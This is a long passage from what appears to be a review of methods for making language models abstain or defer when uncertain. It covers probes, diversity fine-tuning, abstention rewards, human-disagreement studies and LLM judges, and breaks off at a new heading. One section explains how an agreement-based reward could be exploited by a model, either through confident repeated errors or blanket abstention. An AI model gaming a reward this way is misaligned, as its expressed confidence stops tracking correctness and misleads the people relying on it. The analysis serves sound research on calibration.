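Comparing models' answers does not reveal mistakes that the models share. Hamidieh and colleagues say that in "what we expect to be the usual case", models that are all wrong still give different answers, but this is an expectation rather than a measurement. They chose models of similar design that probably had overlapping training data, which could make shared mistakes more likely. Such mistakes may have affected the results on TruthfulQA, where accuracy at 80% coverage fell from 75.0% to 73.0% when they switched to total disagreement. They attribute the weak results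 to questions with several valid answers, but different models could easily have learned the misconceptions in TruthfulQA from the same websites.

The developer needs labels only to choose the cutoff. The number of samples stays the same, but the developer has to run or pay for more than one model. A single extra model can be enough. With Mistral 7B as the main model, Hamidieh and colleagues improved the AUROC by adding a model less than half its size, though larger ones helped more on TriviaQA.

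### Training a probe on the model's internal states

A model's internal activity may differ between questions it answers correctly and questions it gets wrong, even if its answers never vary. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, look for such differences with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input and predicts whether the answer will be right. They record the state at the last word of the prompt, just before the model begins to answer, so the probe gives each question one score regardless of which answer the model then produces. This is not a limitation for repeated errors, because the model gives the same answer every time.

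They used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, a biomedical set called BioASQ, and a set of medical exam questions. For each model and dataset, they trained the probe on 700 labelled questions, chose the cutoff on 150 and tested on the remaining 150. A second small classifier combined the probe's output with semantic entropy from ten samples. The table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA.

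| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The probe helped most with Qwen, which gave unanimous answers to many questions. These answers all had an entropy of zero, whether right or wrong, but the wrong ones often had a worse probe score. On its own, the probe ranked Qwen's answers better than sampling ten answers did. For Llama and Ministral, however, adding the probe to semantic entropy made the ranking worse.

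Phillips and colleagues describe the improvement in AUROC as consistent across all three datasets. Their detailed results support this mainly for scores that take less computation, such as answer likelihood. Adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the AUROC for only five of the twelve pairs of model and dataset, and lowered the average AUROC on both medical datasets. With 150 test questions per pair, most of these differences could be due to chance.

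Phillips and colleagues trained the second classifier on the same 700 questions as the probe, which may have contributed to the losses. A probe is usually more accurate on its training questions than on new ones, so the classifier may have learned to give it too much weight. The researchers acknowledge this bias but describe it as mild. A developer could avoid it by training the probe and the second classifier on separate questions.

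They also checked how closely the system met error targets of 5% to 30%. With semantic entropy alone, Gemma's actual error rate on TriviaQA differed from the target by 21.5 percentage points on average, and adding the probe reduced the gap to 5.7 points. For Qwen, adding the probe widened the gap from 4.5 to 7.7 points, even though it improved the ranking. They chose each cutoff from the observed error rate on 150 questions, without the safety margin of a binomial test, so some large misses were likely with either score.

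In one case, Ministral on BioASQ, combining entropy with the probe brought the error rate below 15% without limiting the system to answering very few questions, which no cutoff on entropy alone could do.

A probe adds almost no computation, and used alone it removes the need to sample multiple answers. But it requires access to the model's internal states and several hundred labelled questions. Phillips and colleagues trained and tested each probe on questions from the same dataset, so their results don't show whether a probe trained on trivia would work on, say, legal questions. A probe will also miss errors that produce the same internal state as knowledge, which may happen when a model has thoroughly absorbed a popular misconception.

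### Fine-tuning a model to vary its answers

Li and colleagues change the model so that it repeats its errors less often. They ask a language model to reword the right answer to each training question in several ways, then train the model on all the versions. A second method, direct preference optimization, trains the model to prefer an output that lists several different wordings of the right answer over one that repeats nearly the same wording.

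Both methods train the model to vary its wording, but not its meaning. The hope is that the model will reword an answer it has learned but start to give different answers when it hasn't learned one. Li and colleagues report that wording became more varied for all questions, while disagreement in meaning grew mainly when the model was wrong.

They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three datasets. The control was ordinary fine-tuning, with one wording per answer. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy, and the last row is the average over all nine model-dataset pairs.

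| Model and questions | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Both diversity methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.732 | 0.803 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 0.657 | 0.660 | 0.689 |
| Average of all nine pairs | 0.712 | 0.736 | 0.761 |

The combined method beat the control in all nine cases, but about half of the average gain over the original model came from ordinary fine-tuning. AUROC also doesn't measure how many questions the fine-tuned models answered correctly, so a developer should check that this number hasn't dropped before replacing a model.

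The training used up to 10,000 questions with known answers. It doesn't reduce the computation needed in deployment, because the system still has to draw about ten samples per question. Errors that the model makes with near certainty may survive, because training it to reword its answers gives no signal that they are wrong.

### Rewarding agreement

Another option is to train the model to express doubt itself, so that a deployed system needs only one answer per question. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) trains a model to follow each answer with "sure" or "unsure", and the system treats "unsure" as an abstention. During training, the model answers each question ten times, and a program groups the answers by meaning. An answer earns one point if it is marked "sure" and belongs to a group of at least five, or if it is marked "unsure" and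 belongs to a smaller group.

This reward depends on whether the answers agree, not on whether they are correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, each answer earns a point for "sure" and nothing for "unsure", so the training teaches it to be confident in the error. An and Xu recognized that a model could exploit this and added a second reward for correct answers, with four times the weight of the first.

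The second reward helps if at least one of the ten answers is right, because right answers then earn more than wrong ones. If all ten are wrong, none earns the second reward, and the only difference left between them is the point for saying "sure". The table compares both versions of this reward with one that penalizes wrong answers directly.

| Training method | Reward for a repeated wrong answer, given with confidence | Reward for doubt or abstention |
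|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 1 | 0 |
| Agreement plus right answers | 1 | 0 |
| Terven and colleagues' penalty, at a cutoff of 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |

The experiments don't show how often this happens. When An and Xu removed the reward for right answers, the model failed in the opposite way and abstained on almost every question. It could earn full points by giving scattered wrong answers and labeling them all "unsure", the same score it would get for repeating one answer and labeling it "sure".

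Their choice of training questions probably affected which way the model failed. They removed every question with a semantic entropy below 1, including all those with unanimous sampled answers, and explain that such questions could lead the model to abstain too rarely. That explanation supports the concern about repeated errors, but the removal also meant that the model began training without the questions on which it would have been rewarded for repeating an error. The experiment therefore can't show that rewarding agreement is safe when a training set includes those questions.

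With both rewards, the method worked fairly well. An and Xu trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 15,000 questions about factual relations and tested them on other sets. Their main score, from 0 to 100, combines how well a model still answers questions the original model got right and how well it abstains on those the original got wrong. On TriviaQA, Qwen scored 81.1 with their method and 54.4 with R-Tuning, which trains the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had answered wrongly. On questions like those in the training set, R-Tuning scored higher, with 82.7 against 76.6.

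The score counts all errors alike, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining errors are repeated. The method also needs correct answers for all its training questions, although the agreement part alone would not.

### Rewarding right answers

If the reward depends on an answer key, training no longer rewards confidence in a repeated error, but a common training technique can still fail to correct the error. The technique samples a group of answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. When all the answers are wrong and receive the same reward, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

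Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, avoid this by making the reward depend on stated confidence as well. They pool the sampled answers to several questions and rank them from least to most confident. An answer with rank $r$ in a pool of $N$ receives the weight

$$\alpha = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \frac{1}{N-j+1}$$

A right answer receives a reward of $+\alpha$ and a wrong one $-\alpha$, where the weight $\alpha$ increases with the answer's confidence rank in the pool. In a pool of four, the weights from lowest to highest confidence are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. If the model gives the same wrong answer twice, once with the highest confidence and once with the lowest, the rewards are −2.08 and −0.25. Training can use this difference to lower the model's confidence in the error even if no sample contains the right answer, but the difference disappears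 if the model states the same confidence every time.

Luo and colleagues report that their method achieves a better trade-off between coverage and selective risk than rewards for accuracy alone or for accuracy and calibration, on tasks both similar to and different from the training tasks. The most confident answers get the most weight because the weights come from the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, which a few very confident errors can raise sharply.

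Terven and colleagues tested a simpler reward on Qwen3-14B. For a cutoff $\tau$, a right answer scores $1-\tau$ points, a wrong answer loses $\tau$, and "I don't know" scores zero, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above $\tau$. When the model repeats an error, the penalty provides a training signal only if at least one sampled reply is "I don't know", because otherwise every reply in the group loses the same amount.

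They tried four versions of this training, with three runs of each. They compared the results with a calibrated self-check by the original model and with a selector, a separately trained copy of the model that estimates whether a given answer is right. They trained the selector on the original model's answers to 2,000 questions, with four answers per question, each marked right or wrong. The table averages the results over cutoffs of 0.65 and 0.85. The row for training with rewards shows the version that scored the most points.

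| Method | Coverage, TriviaQA | Error rate | Points per question | Coverage, Natural Questions | Error rate | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the cutoff | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Training with rewards | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated self-check | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

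Training with rewards made the model much more selective than an instruction alone, but on TriviaQA the trained model scored fewer points than the calibrated self-check, which does not change the model. Varying the penalty with the requested cutoff, instead of fixing it, improved the score in two runs and lowered it in the third. Three runs of each version are too few to show which works best, and the training used only 504 questions, so the experiment is weak evidence against reward training in general.

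The selector answered more TriviaQA questions than the self-check and made fewer errors. Training it took about 40 minutes per run, compared with two hours for the reward training. Each deployed answer requires one extra scoring call but no repeated samples. Because the selector scores the answer itself, it can give different scores to two answers even when the samples agree unanimously on each. Terven and colleagues didn't compare it with answer spread, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

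On Natural Questions, every method scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated the selector on TriviaQA and applied it to the new questions unchanged. With a cutoff of 0.85, it should have answered only when the answer had at least an 85% chance of being right, but about a third of its answers were marked wrong. Some of these may have been right answers missing from the key, but the selector's total was still slightly negative after the researchers corrected the cases they had reviewed.

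In principle, labels can expose a mistake that several models share, because the answer key doesn't depend on the models' answers. But a selector learns only from the questions in its training set, so for a new question it has to infer from similar cases whether the answer is wrong. It also starts from the same model that made the mistake.

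## Annotation studies: whether models vary where people disagree

Many labelling jobs have no answer key, because careful readers give different answers to the same item. A developer might want a cutoff on the spread of a model's sampled answers to catch these items as well as errors, so that a person or a panel can decide them. This works only if the model's answers vary on the items people disagree about. To test this, researchers collect several human labels per item and compare the disagreement among people with the variation in the model's answers.

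### Why people give different labels

People sometimes label the same item differently because the item or the instructions are ambiguous. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. When they judged whether parliamentary speeches used emotive rhetoric, they agreed no more often than expected by chance. One speaker had praised a colleague's "distinguished record" of campaigning for a local hospital, and the instructions didn't specify whether a routine courtesy counts as emotive. In another task, more detailed instructions raised their agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer instructions can therefore reduce some disagreement, whereas collecting more labels would only measure it.

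People also differ in their values, so two readers may understand a comment in the same way but disagree about whether it is hateful. They may also differ in their thresholds, since a reader may find the comment mildly hateful but keep the label for worse cases. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) provides some evidence of differing thresholds. Annotators who labelled the same dataset used each label at different overall rates.

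Finally, some disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried to limit the effect of carelessness by building one of their test sets only from texts on which at least two annotators disagreed with the majority, since two people are less likely than one to dissent by accident. But we can't tell from the votes alone which of these sources produced a split.

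### ChaosNLI and its hundred votes

Most datasets have three to five labels per item, which is too few to measure a split well. If 60% of all readers would say yes to a question and 40% no, three randomly chosen readers will all agree 28% of the time. ChaosNLI, which Nie, Zhou and Bansal published in 2020, has 100 labels for each of more than 4,600 items. The items come from older datasets, and on 22% of them the majority of the 100 people chose a different label from the original one.

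The task is natural language inference. For most items in the dataset, annotators read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or could be either true or false. In an invented example, the first sentence is "A man in a suit is running for a train" and the second is "The man is late". Some people would say the second follows because they see no other reason for him to run, while others would say he may just be cautious. The table gives possible votes for this item and for an easy one ("A dog is sleeping on a sofa" and "An animal is asleep"), with the answers of two imaginary models.

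| Item | Answer | 100 people | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running man | Follows | 44% | 10% | 50% |
| | Either | 55% | 90% | 50% |
| | Contradicts | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Sleeping dog | Follows | 99% | 100% | 50% |
| | Either | 1% | 0% | 50% |
| | Contradicts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One test of these models is whether their spread is higher on the items that divide people. Model A passes, and Model B fails because its spread is the same on every item. A separate test is whether a model's distribution of answers matches the human one. A simple measure of the gap is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the share of votes that would have to move to make the two distributions equal. For the running man, the gap is 35 points for Model A and 6 for Model B.

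A developer who only wants to find divisive items needs the first property. With Model A, a rule that defers whenever any sample differs from the others would defer on the running man and answer the question about the dog. The second property matters if the developer wants to report the split itself, for example to tell a moderator that about four in ten readers would object to a comment.

Ni and colleagues also measure the two properties separately. They point out that if 20% of people say yes and a model says yes 80% of the time, the spread is identical but the majority is reversed. A system could still use the spread to defer on such an item, but if it answered, it would give the minority's view.

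### Early results on ChaosNLI

Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, tested nine models, including GPT-3 and several versions of Google's Flan-T5. They sampled some models repeatedly, but the paper gives the number of samples as 100 in one place and 500 in another. For GPT-3 and Stable Vicuna, an open chatbot, they used the label probabilities from a single response.

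The models did poorly on both questions. Lee and colleagues plotted the entropy of the models' answers against the entropy of the human votes and saw no correlation. The newer of the two GPT-3 versions had entropy below 0.1 on most items, although people were usually divided.

On the 100 most divisive items, the gap between the human votes and the model's distribution was 49 points for that version of GPT-3 and 24 for Stable Vicuna, the smallest gap among the nine models. Yet Stable Vicuna was the least accurate model, and on one part of ChaosNLI it was right 34% of the time, about as often as guessing among three labels. Lee and colleagues call its close match a coincidence, but any model that is uncertain about nearly everything, like Model B in the table, would do well on items chosen for their split votes. A small gap on divisive items is good evidence only if the model also agrees with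 people on the easy ones. All these models are long out of date, so the results are of historical interest.

### What reasoning changes

Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave ChaosNLI items to seven open reasoning models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the models' label probabilities before and after the reasoning and compared both with the human votes using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Across the seven models and three parts of the dataset, the divergence fell after the reasoning in 19 of 21 cases. The improvements were mostly small, and accuracy sometimes fell too. For a Qwen model on one part, the divergence fell from 0.093 to 0.080 and accuracy from 69% to 64%.

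To find out where the improvement came from, Chen and colleagues gave each model's reasoning to the other models. On the same part of the dataset, the choice of reasoning text accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy, so models that read the same text nearly always picked the same top answer. But the text accounted for only 9% of the variation in divergence. The choice of model accounted for 83% (68% and 77% on the other two parts), so the probabilities of the other answers depended mostly on which model read the text.

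If a reasoning text nearly determines the answer, sampled answers will differ mainly when their reasoning texts reach different conclusions. The experiment doesn't measure how often that happens, because it uses label probabilities rather than repeated samples.

Ni and colleagues compared repeated sampling with asking the model to state what proportion of people would choose a label. They tested both methods on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. In 95% of 120 matched comparisons, the stated proportions tracked the amount of human disagreement better than ten samples did. On the most divisive texts, the stated proportions were closer to the human distribution 98% of the time.

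Part of this advantage comes from the prompts. For the sampling method, Ni and colleagues asked the model for the most likely human label. A model that correctly expects 60% of people to call a comment hateful should then answer "hateful" in all ten samples. The result is good evidence for asking about proportions when a developer wants to know how people would split, but weaker evidence about samples in which the model gives its own judgement.

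Ni and colleagues also found that training models to reason on problems with checkable answers made them match people less well on the texts where people disagreed most. On those texts, the reasoning models did better than comparable ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step improved the match 70% of the time. The reasoning models' worse results don't contradict those on ChaosNLI, because Chen and colleagues compared each reasoning model with itself before it had reasoned, while Ni and colleagues compared each one with a differently trained model.

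### Emotion labels

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used repeated samples on a larger scale in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*. Four models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B) labeled the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, each of which three to five people had also labeled. Each model labeled every comment 40 times, ten at each of four temperatures.

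The entropy of the models' labels had a rank correlation of 0.20 to 0.24 with the entropy of the human labels, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model that other developers had trained on this collection of comments, reached 0.47. Some of its advantage may come from test comments that were in its training data. Each comment also has few human labels, which makes the human entropy noisy and lowers every correlation.

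These correlations are a poor measure of answer spread, because the prompt told the models to list every emotion that applied. A model that answers "joy, gratitude" all ten times still has an entropy above zero, because its labels are split between two emotions. This probably explains why GPT-5.4-mini had almost the same correlation at temperature 0 (0.22), where repeated answers should hardly differ, as at temperature 1 (0.21). For that model, the correlation seems to come from how many emotions each answer lists. For the two open models, the correlation rose between temperature 0 and 0.7, so differences between samples may have contributed to it.

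The models' distributions were also far from the human ones. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.45 to 0.59, compared with 0.30 for RoBERTa, and adjusting the output using human labels reduced it by at most 14%. Qwen had the lowest divergence of the four models, but Inoshita and colleagues attribute this to how often it chose "neutral", which avoids large errors without matching people's judgements more closely.

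### Several models, several runs and several prompts

Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label 1,400 political texts using the same instructions as the three human coders. The researchers measured pairwise disagreement between models instead of between samples. In the seven studies where the coders agreed most, this disagreement was 7.5% on texts the coders labeled unanimously and 25% on texts that split them. In the other seven studies, the figures were 8.5% and 24%. Disagreement among several models therefore passes the first test fairly clearly.

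Repeated runs of one model did so less reliably. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open models ten times on each text at temperature 1 and counted the texts whose label changed at least once.

| Model | Label changed, people unanimous | Label changed, people split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
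| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

Only the first three differences are statistically significant. Even Qwen2.5 14B, whose label was six times as likely to change on divisive texts, would be little use for finding such texts, because it gave the same label ten times on 94% of them.

The researchers also made 64 versions of each prompt by including or leaving out parts such as the definition and the classification rules. Disagreement among the 64 answers was higher on divisive texts for six of the seven models, including both Gemma models, whose repeated runs showed no significant difference. For Gemma 3 27B in the studies with higher human agreement, it rose from 5.8% to 15.7%. A developer whose model hardly varies between runs might therefore identify divisive texts better by varying the prompt. But some of the 64 versions omit instructions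 that the human coders had, so the experiment doesn't show that simply rewording the prompt would work as well.

Recent commercial models can also vary much less than people. *CogGym* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and machine cognition, measures how much repeated answers to the same item vary at temperature 1. GPT-5.2 had 72% of the variability among people, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%. A model with low variability can't match the human distribution, but it may still rank items usefully by how divisive they are. If it varies only on divisive items, a cutoff that flags even slight variation can find them. The larger practical problem is that ten samples may all agree by chance. A dissenting answer with a probability of 5% will be absent from ten samples 60% of the time.

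### Moral questions

People can agree on every fact and still disagree about a moral question, so moral questions are a natural place to look for variation. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 1,367 scenarios to 28 models, which are now old. One action was clearly preferable in about half the scenarios, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and neither was in the rest, such as telling a white lie. They asked each question in several wordings and sampled the answers. Most models chose the conventional action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, so at this coarse level they passed the first test. However, some models were uncertain in clear cases because their answers changed with the wording, and some consistently preferred one action in ambiguous cases.

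*Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 open models on versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must choose who is harmed. Confidence varied more between models than between moral considerations, so a firm answer may reflect the model's training more than the dilemma. When the researchers randomly switched off parts of each network as it answered, the models became less certain and their choices moved closer to people's. This suggests that the models had been too confident, but the method alters the models rather than using their ordinary samples.

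The more recent *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) tests models on questions about legal philosophy in court opinions, with three human labels per question. The models could answer "uncertain", and they were less certain on questions where the three people agreed less. For most models, disagreements with people usually came from choosing "uncertain" rather than the opposite view. The test measures the models' willingness to abstain, so it doesn't show whether their answers would have varied in the same way if sampled repeatedly.

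### What the spread means for a single item

A correlation across texts doesn't show why a model's label changed on any one of them. GPT-OSS 20B had the clearest signal in the repeated runs. If its rates in the table hold for all 1,400 texts, its label changed on about 273, and the coders disagreed on about 160 of those 273 and were unanimous on the other 113, or four in ten.

Even on the 160 items, the model's and people's answers may have varied for different reasons. For example, readers might disagree about whether a slang word is insulting, while the model's answers vary because it hasn't learned what the word means. This item would count as evidence of a correlation, even though defining the word would remove the model's uncertainty but not the readers' disagreement. Long or badly written texts could also produce a correlation by making both people and models less reliable.

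Disagreement among models can also predict error. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The more the three models disagreed, the less often their majority vote matched the experts' label. This study treats disagreement as a sign that an item is difficult, rather than ambiguous as Nakamura and colleagues do, but the same item could be both.

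Scoring a model against the human majority label makes its errors harder to distinguish from reasonable disagreement, because people also tend to match the majority less often on divisive items. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had five people rate each chatbot reply and compared the most common rating with that of a model acting as judge. When all five agreed, the model gave the same rating 63% of the time. When only two of the five agreed, the model matched the most common rating 34% of the time, but individual raters matched it only 47% of the time. Some of the model's apparent errors on such items are therefore disagreements that a careful person might also have had.

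Stronger evidence would come from changing one possible cause and measuring how the spread of answers changes. Nakamura and colleagues came close to this by giving the models the more detailed instructions that had helped the human coders. Most of the recent models then agreed more with the coders, which suggests that unclear rules had contributed to the earlier disagreement. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B agreed less, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complicated for them. But this was a single task with 100 texts, and it measured agreement with people rather than the spread of repeated answers. If a model's samples split 6–4 on a comment, a developer still has to ask several people to learn whether they would also disagree.

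## Experiments that set the cutoff by agreement with people

Developers can use human judgements of a few hundred items to choose a cutoff. Researchers have mostly tried this on judging text, where a language model reads a request and two replies and says which reply is better. Developers use the model's judgements to compare chatbots, because paying people to read a million pairs of replies would cost too much. The task has no answer key, so a judgement counts as right if it matches a human preference. The model should decline to judge when people would probably disagree with it.

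A model's judgement can agree with people's and still be wrong. In an example from Jung and colleagues, a user asks "Who is Nicola Tesla?" One chatbot replies "A great electrical engineer", and the other writes a full paragraph that calls Tesla "she". All the annotators and the model acting as judge preferred the paragraph, so the model's judgement counts as right.

### Simulated Annotators

Jung and colleagues call their confidence score Simulated Annotators. They take five people who have each compared five pairs of replies, and write one prompt per person. The prompt shows that person's five choices and asks the model to predict which reply the same person would prefer in a new pair. The program reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B" and averages them over the five prompts. The judge picks the reply with the higher average, and that average is its confidence:

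$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} P(y \mid x, \text{examples from person } j)$$

Suppose the five prompts give reply A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The judge's confidence in A is the average, 0.68, so it would decline if the cutoff were 0.75. If votes were counted instead, A would get four out of five, or 0.8, and the judge would answer. Averaging the probabilities takes into account that two of those four votes were weak.

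Many datasets have only one label per item, so they can't show how one person's choices differ from another's. For these, Jung and colleagues use a variant in which each prompt contains different examples, labelled with the majority choice or the only label available.

If a model replies with one letter and gives "A" a probability of 0.9, repeating the same prompt will produce "A" in about nine samples out of ten. Those samples only estimate a probability that the developer can often read directly. New examples in the prompt can change that probability, so varying them tests whether the judgement depends on the rest of the prompt. When Nakamura and colleagues varied their instructions, they similarly found disagreement that repeated runs had missed.

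Repeated sampling can add information if the model reasons before it answers, because each sample may reason differently. Jung and colleagues tested this with Mistral 7B, sampling 20 lines of reasoning per pair of replies to chat requests (AlpacaEval) or summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). Semantic entropy over the reasoning texts had an AUROC of 0.572 on AlpacaEval and 0.650 on TL;DR. Averaging the probability of the verdict over the 20 samples gave 0.527 and 0.637. Simulated Annotators reached 0.632 and 0.654 with five short calls, clearly better on AlpacaEval and about equal to semantic entropy on TL;DR.

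### Prompts with random labels

The table shows how several scores performed with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the observed rate of agreement with people.

| Score | Calibration error, AlpacaEval | AUROC, AlpacaEval | Calibration error, TL;DR | AUROC, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
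| Five prompts, random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Five prompts, majority labels | 0.106 | 0.718 | 0.062 | 0.755 |
| Five prompts, one person's labels each | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

Likelihood and stated confidence were both off by about 20 percentage points, mainly because the judge was too confident. Simulated Annotators cut the error by more than half and also helped weaker judges. For Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval, it lowered the calibration error from 0.374 with likelihood to 0.075 and raised the AUROC from 0.457, which is worse than chance, to 0.632.

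For the row with random labels, Jung and colleagues kept the example pairs but assigned the preferences by coin flip, so the prompts contained no information about anyone's taste. These prompts still produced 85% of the improvement in calibration over likelihood on AlpacaEval and 75% on TL;DR. This casts doubt on the idea, suggested by the name, that the improvement comes from imitating different people. Contradictory examples may instead make the model less sure of everything, which would make an overconfident model better calibrated.

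AUROC is the more useful column for choosing a cutoff. On AlpacaEval, random labels again account for most of the AUROC gain over likelihood. On TL;DR, they account for almost none of it, but the total gain is only 0.024. Labels from individual people did no better than majority labels on TL;DR and only slightly better on AlpacaEval, so a developer who has just one label per item loses little.

### Meeting a target for agreement

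Jung and colleagues then used the score to set cutoffs for three judges working in sequence. Mistral 7B judges each pair first. If its confidence is below its cutoff, the pair goes to GPT-3.5 Turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4 Turbo. If all three abstain, the system gives no verdict. The researchers chose each cutoff with the binomial bound and fixed-sequence testing, using only the calibration pairs on which the earlier judges had abstained. They divided the 10% failure probability equally among the judges so that the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

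Each of the 1,000 runs split the labelled pairs at random, using 500 for calibration and the rest for testing. A run succeeded if the accepted judgements matched the human labels at least as often as the target rate. The target was 90% on TL;DR and 85% on ChatArena, a set of votes from a website where users compare two chatbots.

| Method | Coverage, TL;DR | Runs that met the target | Coverage, ChatArena | Runs that met the target |
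|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no cutoff | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, cutoff equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, lowest cutoff that met the target in calibration | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, cutoffs chosen by statistical test | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Setting the cutoff equal to the target assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. This failed in nearly every run on ChatArena. The next method picks a cutoff at which agreement on the calibration labels barely meets the target. Because this leaves no safety margin, the true agreement is about as likely to fall below the target as above it, and only about half the runs succeeded. With the statistical test, about 91% succeeded, in line with the method's 90% guarantee.

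The table can't show whether the test reduces coverage as little as the figures suggest, because the tested system had three judges while the other rows use GPT-4 Turbo alone. A fair measure of the reduction would apply both ways of choosing a cutoff to the same judges.

The sequence saved money. On ChatArena, GPT-4 Turbo made 17.5% of the accepted judgements. With an 80% target and one prompt per judge, the sequence covered 77.6% of the pairs at 21.5% of the cost of using GPT-4 Turbo on every pair. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Mixtral, a cheaper open model, lowered coverage to 68.3% and the cost to 12.6%. Both versions met the target in more than 90% of runs.

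Using five prompts instead of one made little difference. For the 85% target on ChatArena, a single prompt with five examples gave coverage of 60.9%, compared with 63.2% for five prompts, which cost more than four times as much. With one prompt there is only one simulated annotator, so the score can't reflect disagreement between annotators. Most of the coverage in this experiment therefore came from the likelihood the judge assigned to a verdict after reading some examples.

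Agreement was harder to reach on Auto-J, a smaller dataset in which people could also call a tie. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 63.2% of all items. With an 80% target, the three judges covered 42.6% of the items and met the target in 90.2% of runs. In Jung and colleagues' test on replies from new chatbots, coverage fell from 72.1% with an 80% target to 55.4% with an 85% target and 31.8% with a 90% target.

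These coverage figures are for judges from 2023 and 2024. A stronger judge should be able to accept more pairs at the same target level of agreement with people, up to a limit set by how often people agree with each other.

### What the judges declined

Jung and colleagues tested whether the judges had declined the pairs that people found hard. They had three to five people choose a reply in each of 600 ChatArena pairs, and measured agreement as the share who chose the more popular reply. With a 90% target, this share averaged 0.815 on declined pairs and 0.902 on accepted ones, a statistically significant difference. Declined and accepted pairs did not differ significantly in the relative length of the two replies or in how many words the replies shared, so the judges weren't simply declining pairs whose replies looked alike.

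Still, 0.815 is a high level of agreement, slightly more than a 4–1 vote among five people. The means and variances in the paper imply that people were unanimous on roughly four in ten declined pairs and seven in ten accepted ones. The estimates are similar whether we assume three, four or five people per pair. The judges therefore declined many pairs on which people agreed and accepted many on which people were split.

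A single reviewer can settle the declined pairs on which people agree, but those on which people disagree may need a panel. The confidence score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a developer would need another signal to decide which pairs to send to a panel.

Disagreement among people also limits how high the target can be. ChatArena has one person's vote per pair, so even a judge that always picked the reply most people prefer would match that vote on about 90% of the accepted pairs, because about 10% of people prefer the other reply. To reach 95%, the judge would have to accept fewer pairs, keeping those on which nearly everyone agrees. Majority labels would remove this limit, but they have their own problems when the vote is close.

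### Asking in both orders

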